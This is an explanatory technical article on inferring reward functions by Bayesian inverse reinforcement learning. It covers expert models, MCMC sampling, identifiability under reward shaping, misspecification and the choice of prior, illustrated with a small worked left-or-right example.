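# Inverse reinforcement learning by sampling reward functions: procedure, computing cost and data requirements

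## What it means to infer a reward by sampling

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off several aims, and watching a competent driver is easier than specifying the exact trade-offs. Engineers have since applied IRL to navigation in Google Maps and to automated driving (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

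Some users want to know the reward itself, for instance to learn what motivates an animal or an opponent in a game. Others want to use the reward to choose actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the first task reward learning and the second apprenticeship learning. Knowing the reward lets an apprentice make a new plan when the environment changes and copying the expert's actions is of little use.

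### Decision processes and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

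A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Most of what follows rests on the optimal Q-value,

Q\*(s, a) = r(s) + γ · E[V\*(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V\*(s′) is the highest Q\* available there. In words, Q\*(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible ever after. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q\* in every state. Finding Q\* for a given reward function means solving a planning problem, which is cheap in a toy environment and expensive in a large one.

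Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated this for Markov decision processes in which everything is known except the reward function r. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms, two for a policy known in full and one for a policy seen only through a finite set of trajectories. In all three cases, the large number of possible reward functions was an obstacle.

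### Why one reward is too few

The simplest member of that set is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it fits any expert. More data does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward.

Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even after degenerate ones are ruled out, as a small example from Ramachandran and Amir shows. Their environment has four states, and the expert prefers action a1 in all of them. From one state, a1 leads to s1, s2 or s3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and every other action has a deterministic outcome. A high reward at any one of s1, s2 or s3 explains the behaviour, because the policy keeps trying to return to that state. None of these three reward functions is degenerate, and the differences between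 them matter when the environment changes. If a new action lets the agent choose which of the three states it reaches, the best choice differs under each reward function.

Many IRL methods nevertheless return one reward function, so they need a rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies, which they could compute by linear programming. Later maximum margin methods develop the same idea. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach works badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when the expert makes mistakes or when the planning model leaves out something the expert can see.

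Their own remedy uses a probability distribution over paths, but it still produces a single reward function, not a distribution over reward functions. Each path has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when each action has only one possible outcome. The algorithm then finds the one set of reward weights that makes the observed paths most probable. The resulting reward function can be useful for prediction. Trained on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took on withheld trips, compared with 75.3% for a maximum margin method.

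A single reward estimate may be enough for someone who wants only to match the expert in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert's, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. A single estimate is less useful for judging how badly a policy might do or which further demonstration would be worth collecting, because it omits the other rewards that fitted equally well or nearly so. Bajgar and colleagues add that a limited set of demonstrations brings a second source of uncertainty. The alternative is to keep all the candidate rewards and assign a probability to each.

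### From demonstrations to probabilities

Bayes' rule does the attaching. Let D stand for the demonstrations, a list of state-action pairs. Then

p(r | D) = p(D | r) · p(r) / p(D).

The prior p(r) is the probability of a reward function r before observing the expert. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability that an expert with reward r would produce the observed behavior D. Dividing their product by p(D), so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior p(r | D).

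The likelihood requires a model of how the expert chooses actions. In the most common model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the pairs in D. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the probability that the expert chooses a best action approaches 1.

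An example small enough to work by hand shows the rule in operation. An expert stands in a start state with reward 0 and can go left or right. Left leads to an absorbing state, one that the expert never leaves, with reward L on every step; right leads to another with reward R. Each of L and R is −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine candidate reward functions. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1/9. A reward of L for ever, starting one step from now, is worth 0.9 × 10 × L = 9L, so Q\* is 9L for left and 9R for right. Multiplying by β leaves plain L and R, and the model of the expert becomes

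P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(L − R)).

Under a uniform prior, each candidate has a prior probability of 1/9, or 0.111. The table gives the posterior after the expert has gone right once, and after it has gone right on ten out of ten visits to the start state.

| R − L | Candidates (L, R) | P(right) | Posterior of each after one "right" | Posterior of each after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.196 | 0.757 |
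| 1 | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.162 | 0.117 |
| 0 | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.003 |
| −1 | (0, −1), (1, 0) | 0.269 | 0.060 | 0.000005 |
| −2 | (1, −1) | 0.119 | 0.026 | below 0.00000001 |

A method that returns only the best-fitting candidate would return (−1, 1) after either one demonstration or ten. The posterior also shows how strongly the demonstrations support that candidate, giving it a probability of about 0.20 after one and 0.76 after ten. It can also handle an imperfect expert. If the expert had gone right seven times and left three times, only candidates that value both sides equally would make every choice optimal. The posterior would still favor (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with a probability of 0.27 each, while (−1, 1) would fall to 0.09.

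The candidates (−1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal probability in every column because the expert's choice depends only on the difference R − L, which is 1 for both. No number of visits to this start state can distinguish them. This doesn't affect the choice between left and right, but it matters if someone adds a third exit to an absorbing state with a known reward of 0.5. The apprentice should then take the new exit under (−1, 0) but still go right under (0, 1).

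### Drawing candidates by a random walk

Nine candidate reward functions fit in a table, but allowing three reward levels in each of 16 states gives 43 million candidates, and each needs its own Q\*. Most methods let rewards vary continuously, so the candidates cannot be listed at all. Sampling methods therefore draw candidates from the posterior without writing it out in full.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does so by a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step, the algorithm proposes a candidate near the current one and divides the proposal's posterior probability by that of the current candidate. If the ratio is 1 or more, the walk moves to the proposal. If it is less, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stays and counts the current candidate again. After ten "rights", a walk at (0, 1) that proposes (−1, 1) always moves there, while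 a proposal to move back is accepted only about 16% of the time. In the long run, the walk visits every candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, p(D), which would require a sum over all candidates, cancels out. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) singles this out as the advantage of the procedure. However, each draw resembles the one before it, as *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (2023) points out, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

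### Draws, demonstrations and transitions

The question "how many samples does this need?" has three different answers in IRL, because the word can refer to three different things.

A draw is one candidate reward function produced by the sampler. Producing one takes only computing time. In the example after one "right", about 20 of 100 independent draws would be (−1, 1), give or take 4. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share would typically be within half a percentage point of the true figure, 0.196. More draws would not bring the estimate to 0.757, because they only describe the posterior, which the demonstrations have already fixed. Researchers often use few draws. The experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 warm-up steps, then collected 200 draws and generally thinned them to 50 to make neighbouring draws less similar.

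Demonstrations take an expert's time, and they change the posterior itself. Some papers count single state-action pairs and others count whole trajectories, so their counts are not directly comparable. One trajectory may hold hundreds of pairs.

The third count is the number of transitions, which are observed steps of the environment that show where an action leads. In the example, the learner already knows that "right" leads to the right-hand state, so it needs none. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the learner knows the environment's dynamics. A learner without that knowledge must try actions and record what happens, which may take a lot of data even when the expert provides many demonstrations.

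Theoretical papers sometimes count transitions and expert actions together. In Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli's *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner queries a simulator at a state and action it chooses, and each query returns one transition and one expert action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) defines sample complexity as the total number of query rounds, each of which returns one transition and an action from each of several experts. Neither count helps determine how long a sampler should run.

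### What a PAC guarantee promises

Most bounds on these counts give the amount of data that is enough for a result to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ. What the bound guarantees depends on what the error measures and where the probability comes from.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the probably approximately correct (PAC) criterion to a policy. The error is the policy loss, which is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the chosen one, and the probability is over the reward posterior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* applies the criterion to the feasible set, which is the set of all reward functions consistent with the experts' behaviour. The error is then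 the distance between the estimated and true sets, and the probability is over the random data that the learner collects.

The policy version of the guarantee is easy to check in the example. The policy "always go right" loses nothing if R is at least L, 9 if L exceeds R by 1, and 18 if L exceeds R by 2. From the table, after a single demonstration, the chance of losing more than 9 is 0.026 and the chance of losing anything is 0.146. So the policy meets the guarantee for ε = 9 and δ = 0.05, but fails it for ε = 1 and the same δ. After ten demonstrations of "right", the chance of any loss is about one in 100,000.

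The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the model of the expert. Raising β from 1/9 to 1/3, which assumes a more reliable expert, lowers the chance of any loss after one demonstration from 0.146 to 0.022. The policy then passes the test for ε = 1 that it failed before, although the single observation is the same.

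## Choosing a model of the expert, and what it leaves undetermined

The rationality coefficient β is only one part of the model of the expert. The choice of model determines the feasible set, and therefore which questions about the reward function cannot be answered with any number of demonstrations.

### Three models and their feasible sets

In most of the theory, the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, so r(s, a) replaces r(s) from here on. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

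Ng and Russell assumed strict optimality, under which the expert takes only actions with the highest Q\*. Ramachandran and Amir used the model from the left-or-right example, known as softmax, which in full is

π(a|s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)).

The third common model is maximum causal entropy, which grew out of the path model of Ziebart and colleagues. Here the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + H(π(·|s))/β, where the entropy H measures how evenly the expert spreads its choices in a state. The solution is again a softmax, but over a different quantity:

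π(a|s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]), with

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V_soft(s′)] and V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b)).

A softmax expert chooses its current action with some randomness, but values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. A maximum-entropy expert takes its later randomness into account and counts it as a benefit. In the left-or-right example, the two models agree as long as each absorbing state offers a single action. They differ if the right-hand state offers two actions with identical effects. With L = R and β = 1/9, the softmax expert still goes right half the time. The maximum-entropy expert receives a bonus of 9 × log 2 = 6.24 for each step on which it chooses at random between the two identical actions, so it goes right with probability 0.998.

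Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out the feasible set of each model for an expert who visits every state. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Each set contains exactly the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

where V may be any function that gives each state a number. The models differ in the last term:

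- Under strict optimality, A is 0 for the actions the expert takes and any number at or below 0 for the rest.
- Under softmax, A(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)].
- Under maximum causal entropy, A(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s).

With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 64 entries. Under either random model, the policy gives 48 independent numbers, which leaves 16 free, one per state. Strict optimality gives only inequalities, so the set of rewards that fit still has 64 dimensions. The expert's noise therefore adds information. If a strictly optimal expert goes right, R is at least L, but if a softmax expert goes right 73.1% of the time, R − L is 1. The zero reward fits every strictly optimal expert, but it fits a softmax expert only if that expert picks actions uniformly at random.

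Some experts fit none of these models. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) allows the expert's policy to fall short of the optimum by an amount between two known limits. The feasible set then contains every reward under which the observed policy falls short by an amount in that range. If the lower limit is zero, the set includes every reward that would be feasible if the expert were strictly optimal, and usually others.

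Sparse-mistake models assume that the expert acts optimally except at a few isolated steps. In the simplest version, the expert takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise, so a ruinous mistake is as likely as a trivial one, whereas a softmax model makes ruinous mistakes rare. Even if we knew a sparse-mistake policy exactly, we could tell only which actions are best, not how much better they are than the others, as with a strictly optimal expert.

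### Scaling, constants and shaping

Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every Q\* by 5 but doesn't change the ranking of actions, so a learner can't infer the scale of the rewards from a strictly optimal expert. It can if the expert is softmax and β is known, because a softmax expert chooses the better action more often when the gap between Q\* values is larger.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q\* and does not change the expert's choices under any of the three models. This does not hold if rewards stop when the agent reaches a terminal state, because a positive constant then encourages delay and a negative one encourages finishing early.

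Adding a constant to the reward is the simplest case of potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the states, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) from the first move cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The value of every action in a state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

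The left-or-right example shows how different the resulting rewards can look. Let L = 0, R = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows the effect of adding two potentials to this reward.

| Φ at start, left, right | Going left | Going right | Staying left | Staying right | Q\* of left | Q\* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 9, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 | 0 |

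With the potential (0, 0, 10), the reward is 9 for arriving on the right and 0 for staying there. The expert may like being on the right, or may only like going there. The potential (9, 10, 10) produces the candidate (−1, 0), which the posterior could not distinguish from (0, 1) earlier. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an everyday example of this ambiguity: an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

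Under all three rewards, going right is worth 9 more than going left. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves more generally that, for maximum-entropy experts, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits, provided the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Shaping therefore does not harm estimates of policy loss in the environment where the expert acted.

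It can do a lot of harm elsewhere. Suppose someone adds a door from the right-hand state back to the start, and the learner gives this new move a reward of 0. An agent with the original reward stays on the right. An agent that receives 9 for each arrival on the right keeps going back to the start to arrive again, which is worth 47 from the start, compared with 9 for staying. For the second reward to be a true shaping of the original, the new move would need a reward of −10. No demonstration could have taught the learner this value, because the door did not exist then.

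States the expert never visits also leave the reward ambiguous, and the extent of the ambiguity depends on the model of the expert. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the expert is optimal, the reward in unvisited states can vary greatly, but it cannot be so high that the expert should have gone there. Softmax and maximum-entropy experts take every action with some probability, so unlimited demonstrations cover every reachable state, and this ambiguity affects only the rewards of unreachable moves.

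### What a single environment can identify

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao and colleagues, contains the central theorem for maximum-entropy experts. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function V of the states, exactly one reward function has that policy as its optimal policy and V as its value function. The policy carries no direct information about V. Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and only the combination can be inferred from behaviour.

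Setting V to zero gives r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s), which only records how often the expert takes each action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that this reward achieves the highest possible likelihood. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a method has found the expert's reward.

Entropy regularisation only partly resolves the ambiguity in IRL. It makes the optimal policy for a given reward unique, but different rewards can still lead to the same policy, as Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this characterisation to continuous environments and finds that the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and to changes in places that the expert has zero probability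 of visiting.

Skalse and colleagues also let rewards depend on the next state, which leaves more undetermined. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other is indistinguishable from a reward of 1 for both, because only the average affects Q\*. For softmax and maximum-entropy policies, this redistribution and potential shaping are the only sources of ambiguity. The ambiguity does not matter for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but it rules out guarantees about a new one. Wherever the transition probabilities differ, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give any expected reward. A designer can avoid this problem by excluding rewards that depend on the next state.

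Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a setting in which one environment is enough to identify the reward. Their expert follows a maximum entropy policy, its actions have deterministic outcomes, its reward stays the same over time, and it has a fixed number of steps. The fixed number of steps makes identification possible because the expert's choice with one action left depends only on the immediate reward. In the example with β = 1/9, an expert at the start with one action left goes right half the time if it likes being on the right, and 73% of the time if it likes arriving there.

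Their condition concerns the graph of possible moves between state-action pairs. If the expert can get from any pair to any other and the horizon is long enough, the reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. One state in which the agent can stay put is enough to make the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist studying a mouse in a maze build the maze so that the mouse can stand still. They also give a test that runs in time proportional to the number of edges in the graph.

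A deadline does not always make the reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues, who extended the analysis to random transitions, show that identification fails if the expert leaves its starting state and can never return. This is why (−1, 0) and (0, 1) cannot be told apart in the example. They differ by a constant everywhere except at the start, which the expert never revisits. Randomness can also prevent identification. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability, so a constant reward and a reward with a bonus of 10 in one state both produce uniformly random behaviour. In any case, the samplers in the Bayesian literature mostly assume an infinite discounted horizon, where the ambiguity from shaping remains.

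### The rationality coefficient and the size of the reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number k multiplies its Q\* by k, so dividing β by k at the same time leaves β Q\* unchanged. The softmax likelihood therefore depends on β and the reward's scale only through their product.

Suppose the true β is 1/9 and R − L is 1, so the expert goes right 73.1% of the time. With plenty of data, a learner who assumes β = 1/3 infers that R − L is 1/3, and one who assumes β = 1/90 infers that it is 10. Both correctly conclude that going right is better. This holds generally. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that the softmax model is robust to an error of any size in β.

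That robustness covers only the choice of an optimal policy, and practitioners often want more. In the example, going left reduces the return by 9, but the two learners compute reductions of 3 and 90, so a PAC guarantee with a given ε means something different for each. A learner can also choose the wrong policy when part of the reward is known in advance. Suppose it is given L = 0 and a reward of 0.5 per step for a third exit. The true R is 1, so going right is best, but the learner with β = 1/3 estimates R as 1/3 and takes the third exit.

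A prior with a limited range causes a different problem. If the learner assumes β = 1/90 and confines L and R to the interval from −1 to 1, no candidate makes the expert go right more than 55% of the time. The posterior then concentrates near the corner (−1, 1), which fits the expert's behaviour best but still doesn't match it. Estimating β together with the reward avoids these problems only if something else fixes the scale.

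### How a wrong model distorts the reward

Skalse and Abate compared the three models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Strict optimality tolerates no misspecification, softmax tolerates many kinds, and maximum causal entropy falls in between.

The closed forms above show that, under softmax, the inferred A is zero for the action the expert takes most often and negative for the others, so the inferred optimal action is always the most frequent one. If the real expert's most frequent action is a best action in every state, the learned reward gives a correct optimal policy for that environment, however far the other frequencies depart from a softmax. Under strict optimality, by contrast, an expert who occasionally takes every available action is consistent only with rewards that make all actions equally good.

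A softmax expert with L = R goes each way half the time. The right-hand state has two identical actions, so a learner that assumes maximum entropy expects the entropy bonus to draw this expert strongly to the right. To explain the even split, the learner infers that the right-hand state is worse by 6.24 per step. It then plans to avoid that state, although the expert is indifferent between the two.

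Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous than errors in β. None of these three models can detect shaping, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that such a model is not robust to any error in γ. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 treats any addition of the form 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as harmless. If the true value is 0.9, that addition equals a harmless term plus a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because Φ has no upper limit. With Φ = 1,000 on the left, the remainder adds 10 to the learned reward for every step that ends there. This reverses the expert's preference, even though the learned reward fits the demonstrations perfectly under γ = 0.91.

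The same work shows that models that depend on the reward only through its average over next states are also not robust to errors in the transition probabilities, however small. These results are worst cases over an unbounded set of rewards. If the learner fixes β and keeps every reward between −1 and 1, two rewards that fit equally well can differ by a potential of at most about 22, and the remainder in the γ example shrinks to 0.22 per step. Still, someone with ample data and limited time should check γ and the dynamics before refining β. With few demonstrations, β is also worth checking because it controls how concentrated the posterior becomes.

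### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

So far the learner has been given the link between reward and behaviour, except for a few parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, consider the case where this link is unknown. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into policies. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

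The expert who goes right 73.1% of the time may prefer right by 1 and choose by softmax with β = 1/9. It may instead prefer left by 1 and choose with β = −1/9, which favours the option it likes less, or it may have no preference and just a habit of going right. Observing its behaviour, in this environment or any other, cannot distinguish these accounts, because each can produce the same behaviour as the others everywhere.

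Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of the expert's behaviour does not work either. Three degenerate accounts are always available: a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants the opposite, and an agent with no preferences. Each takes barely more space to describe than the policy alone. An accurate account of a human, with real preferences and many biases, is likely to be more complicated, so a rule that favours simplicity would tend to reject it. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from behaviour.

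One option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. They had to assume either that the learner knows the rewards for some tasks or that the expert is close to optimal. A learned planner could outperform a wrongly assumed one, but the network's imprecision offset part of the gain.

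This reply is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it adds an assumption of the kind they call for. Every softmax method also adds one by requiring β to be positive. A better defence is that the assumption can be weak. For planning in the same environment, the expert's most frequent action in each state only has to be a best one, even if the expert does not follow a softmax. People violate even this assumption when they err systematically. If someone wants to save money but overspends most weeks, a softmax learner will infer that they like overspending. The error will not show up as a poor fit, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out.

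### What more demonstrations can and cannot settle

Uncertainty about the expert's policy shrinks with more data. Cao and colleagues note that the observed frequency of each action converges to its true probability in every state that the expert keeps visiting. In the example, 100 visits to the start state determine R − L to within about 0.23, and 10,000 visits to within about 0.02. Estimates for states that the expert seldom enters take longer to become as precise.

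Uncertainty within the feasible set does not shrink. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ imply the same policy, they give every possible set of demonstrations the same likelihood, and so

p(r₁ | D) / p(r₂ | D) = p(r₁) / p(r₂).

Suppose the prior on L and R is uniform between −1 and 1. As visits to the start accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the line from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), where R − L is 1. It stays uniform along that line however many visits are observed. Draws from the posterior will be scattered over the whole line, so the user can at least see that the data don't determine the level of L and R.

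A convention can remove the spread. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero, and Belomestny and colleagues select the compatible reward that minimises a least-squares criterion, though they note that this picks a representative without eliminating the ambiguity. Demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment can reduce the ambiguity itself. Without them, the prior alone determines where along the line the draws fall.

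## Choosing the prior and the candidate rewards

Before sampling, the user has to choose which parameters define a candidate reward, what range they may take, and the prior probability of each candidate. The sampler can return only rewards from this set. When several rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, the prior determines how often each is drawn relative to the others.

### What a candidate consists of

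Ramachandran and Amir give each state one reward. They argue that demonstrations usually carry little information about the value of individual actions, so a separate reward for every action would risk overfitting. Lazzati and Metelli give each state-action pair its own reward. A third option is to describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as the colour of the nearest object, and set r(s) = w · φ(s), so that the sampler draws only the weights w. In a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, a candidate has 100 numbers with one reward per state and 400 with one per state-action pair. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses 16 features for such a grid, so its sampler draws 16 weights.

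*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a prior as any rule that gives a joint distribution over the rewards of any set of state-action pairs. This definition covers all three schemes, as well as continuous environments, where the states can't be listed.

Describing the reward function with fewer numbers makes sampling easier but rules out some experts' policies. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states and two actions, one that stays put and one that switches to the other state. If each state has a single reward, always switching is optimal only when the two rewards are equal. They show that a uniform prior therefore gives this policy a probability of zero, and the same is true of any other continuous prior on the two rewards. If each action has its own reward instead, the policy is easy to explain.

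The range of rewards the prior allows matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the softmax likelihood as doubling β. Ramachandran and Amir keep every reward between −Rmax and Rmax. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a user can instead set the length of the weight vector w to 1, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward.

### Ramachandran and Amir's priors

When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from the same distribution. They suggest four distributions. The last column of the table shows which values of L and R each one makes most probable in the left-or-right example when unlimited data have established only that R − L = 1.

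| Prior | Density of a reward r | Suited to | Most probable (L, R) when R − L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant from −Rmax to Rmax | No prior knowledge | With Rmax = 1, all pairs from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) equally |
| Gaussian | Proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have negligible rewards | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Laplace | Falls exponentially on both sides of 0 | Most states have negligible rewards | All pairs from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) equally |
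| Beta | Proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/Rmax | Planning problems with a few goal states | With Rmax = 2, (0, 1) and (1, 2) |

Users who do not want to choose a limit Rmax can use a uniform prior with no limits, but this is risky with the softmax likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior would stay equally high however large the constant, and a random walk over rewards would drift forever.

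The Laplace density has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it favours a few large rewards over many moderate ones. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known.

The Beta prior is meant for problems where most states have low rewards and a few have high ones, but it fits them poorly. Its density is symmetric, so in a 16-state environment about eight states, on average, would have rewards in the upper half of the range. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit better.

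When the rewards of different states are related, independence throws information away. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours often have similar rewards, because the lock no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The authors borrowed a prior from the Ising model of magnetism:

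p(r) ∝ exp(−J Σ r(s) r(s′) − H Σ r(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to prefer similar rewards.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares priors on generated dungeon games, which have between 10 and 1,000 states and are filled with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. The rewards inferred with an Ising prior were clearly closer to the true ones than those inferred with a uniform or Gaussian prior. The Ising prior was chosen to match a structure expected in these games, so the test shows the benefit of correct domain knowledge but not the cost of wrong knowledge. The paper's main experiment gives some reassurance about mild errors. The true rewards were drawn from a Gaussian and the sampler used a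 uniform prior, but the inferred rewards were still closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm.

### Where the demonstrations carry no information

Demonstrations never change the relative probabilities of rewards that imply the same policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics.

Two users with the same unlimited data can reach different conclusions if they choose different priors. In the earlier example, the third exit has a known reward of 0.5 per step. Under the uniform prior in the table, R ends up evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the third exit is better than going right in half of the draws. Under the Beta prior with Rmax = 2, R is at least 1, so going right is better in every draw.

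The same problem arises in states the expert never visits. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a Gaussian prior centred on zero, on the grounds that assuming no reward in such states is safer than assuming incentives there. But whether zero is neutral depends on the other rewards. If a user's prior allows only negative rewards in the visited states, for instance because every step uses fuel, a reward of zero makes the unvisited states look attractive.

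Shehab and colleagues use sparsity and low rank as priors for choosing within the feasible set of reward functions. Many users don't choose an informative prior. For example, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assumes a uniform prior, although it describes the prior as the place to insert domain knowledge.

### Why a uniform prior favours some policies

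A uniform prior over rewards can favor some policies, because more rewards lead to them than to others. Of the nine candidates in the left-or-right example, three have L = R, two have R − L = 1 and one has R − L = 2. Before any demonstration, the uniform prior therefore gives an indifferent expert a probability of 1/3 and an expert who goes right 88% of the time a probability of 1/9. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which works with a finite list of candidates, makes this weighting explicit by keeping one reward from each redundant set and adding up the set's prior probabilities.

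Lazzati and Metelli prove that the standard uniform prior has this bias. It is uniform over what they call the hypercube, the set of rewards that give every state-action pair a value between −1 and 1. In their example, an agent in the first state can stay there or move to a second state, which has two actions that both keep the agent in it. Two of the four deterministic policies stay in the first state, so a prior that treated policies equally would give staying a probability of 1/2. When γ is close to 1, staying is optimal if its reward is larger than the rewards of both actions in the second state. The probability of this under the uniform prior is 1/3.

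With γ = 0.9 the figure is 0.35, and it would be 0.13 if the second state had ten equivalent actions. Each extra action is another chance of a high reward, so the prior favours states with many actions even before any expert behaviour is observed.

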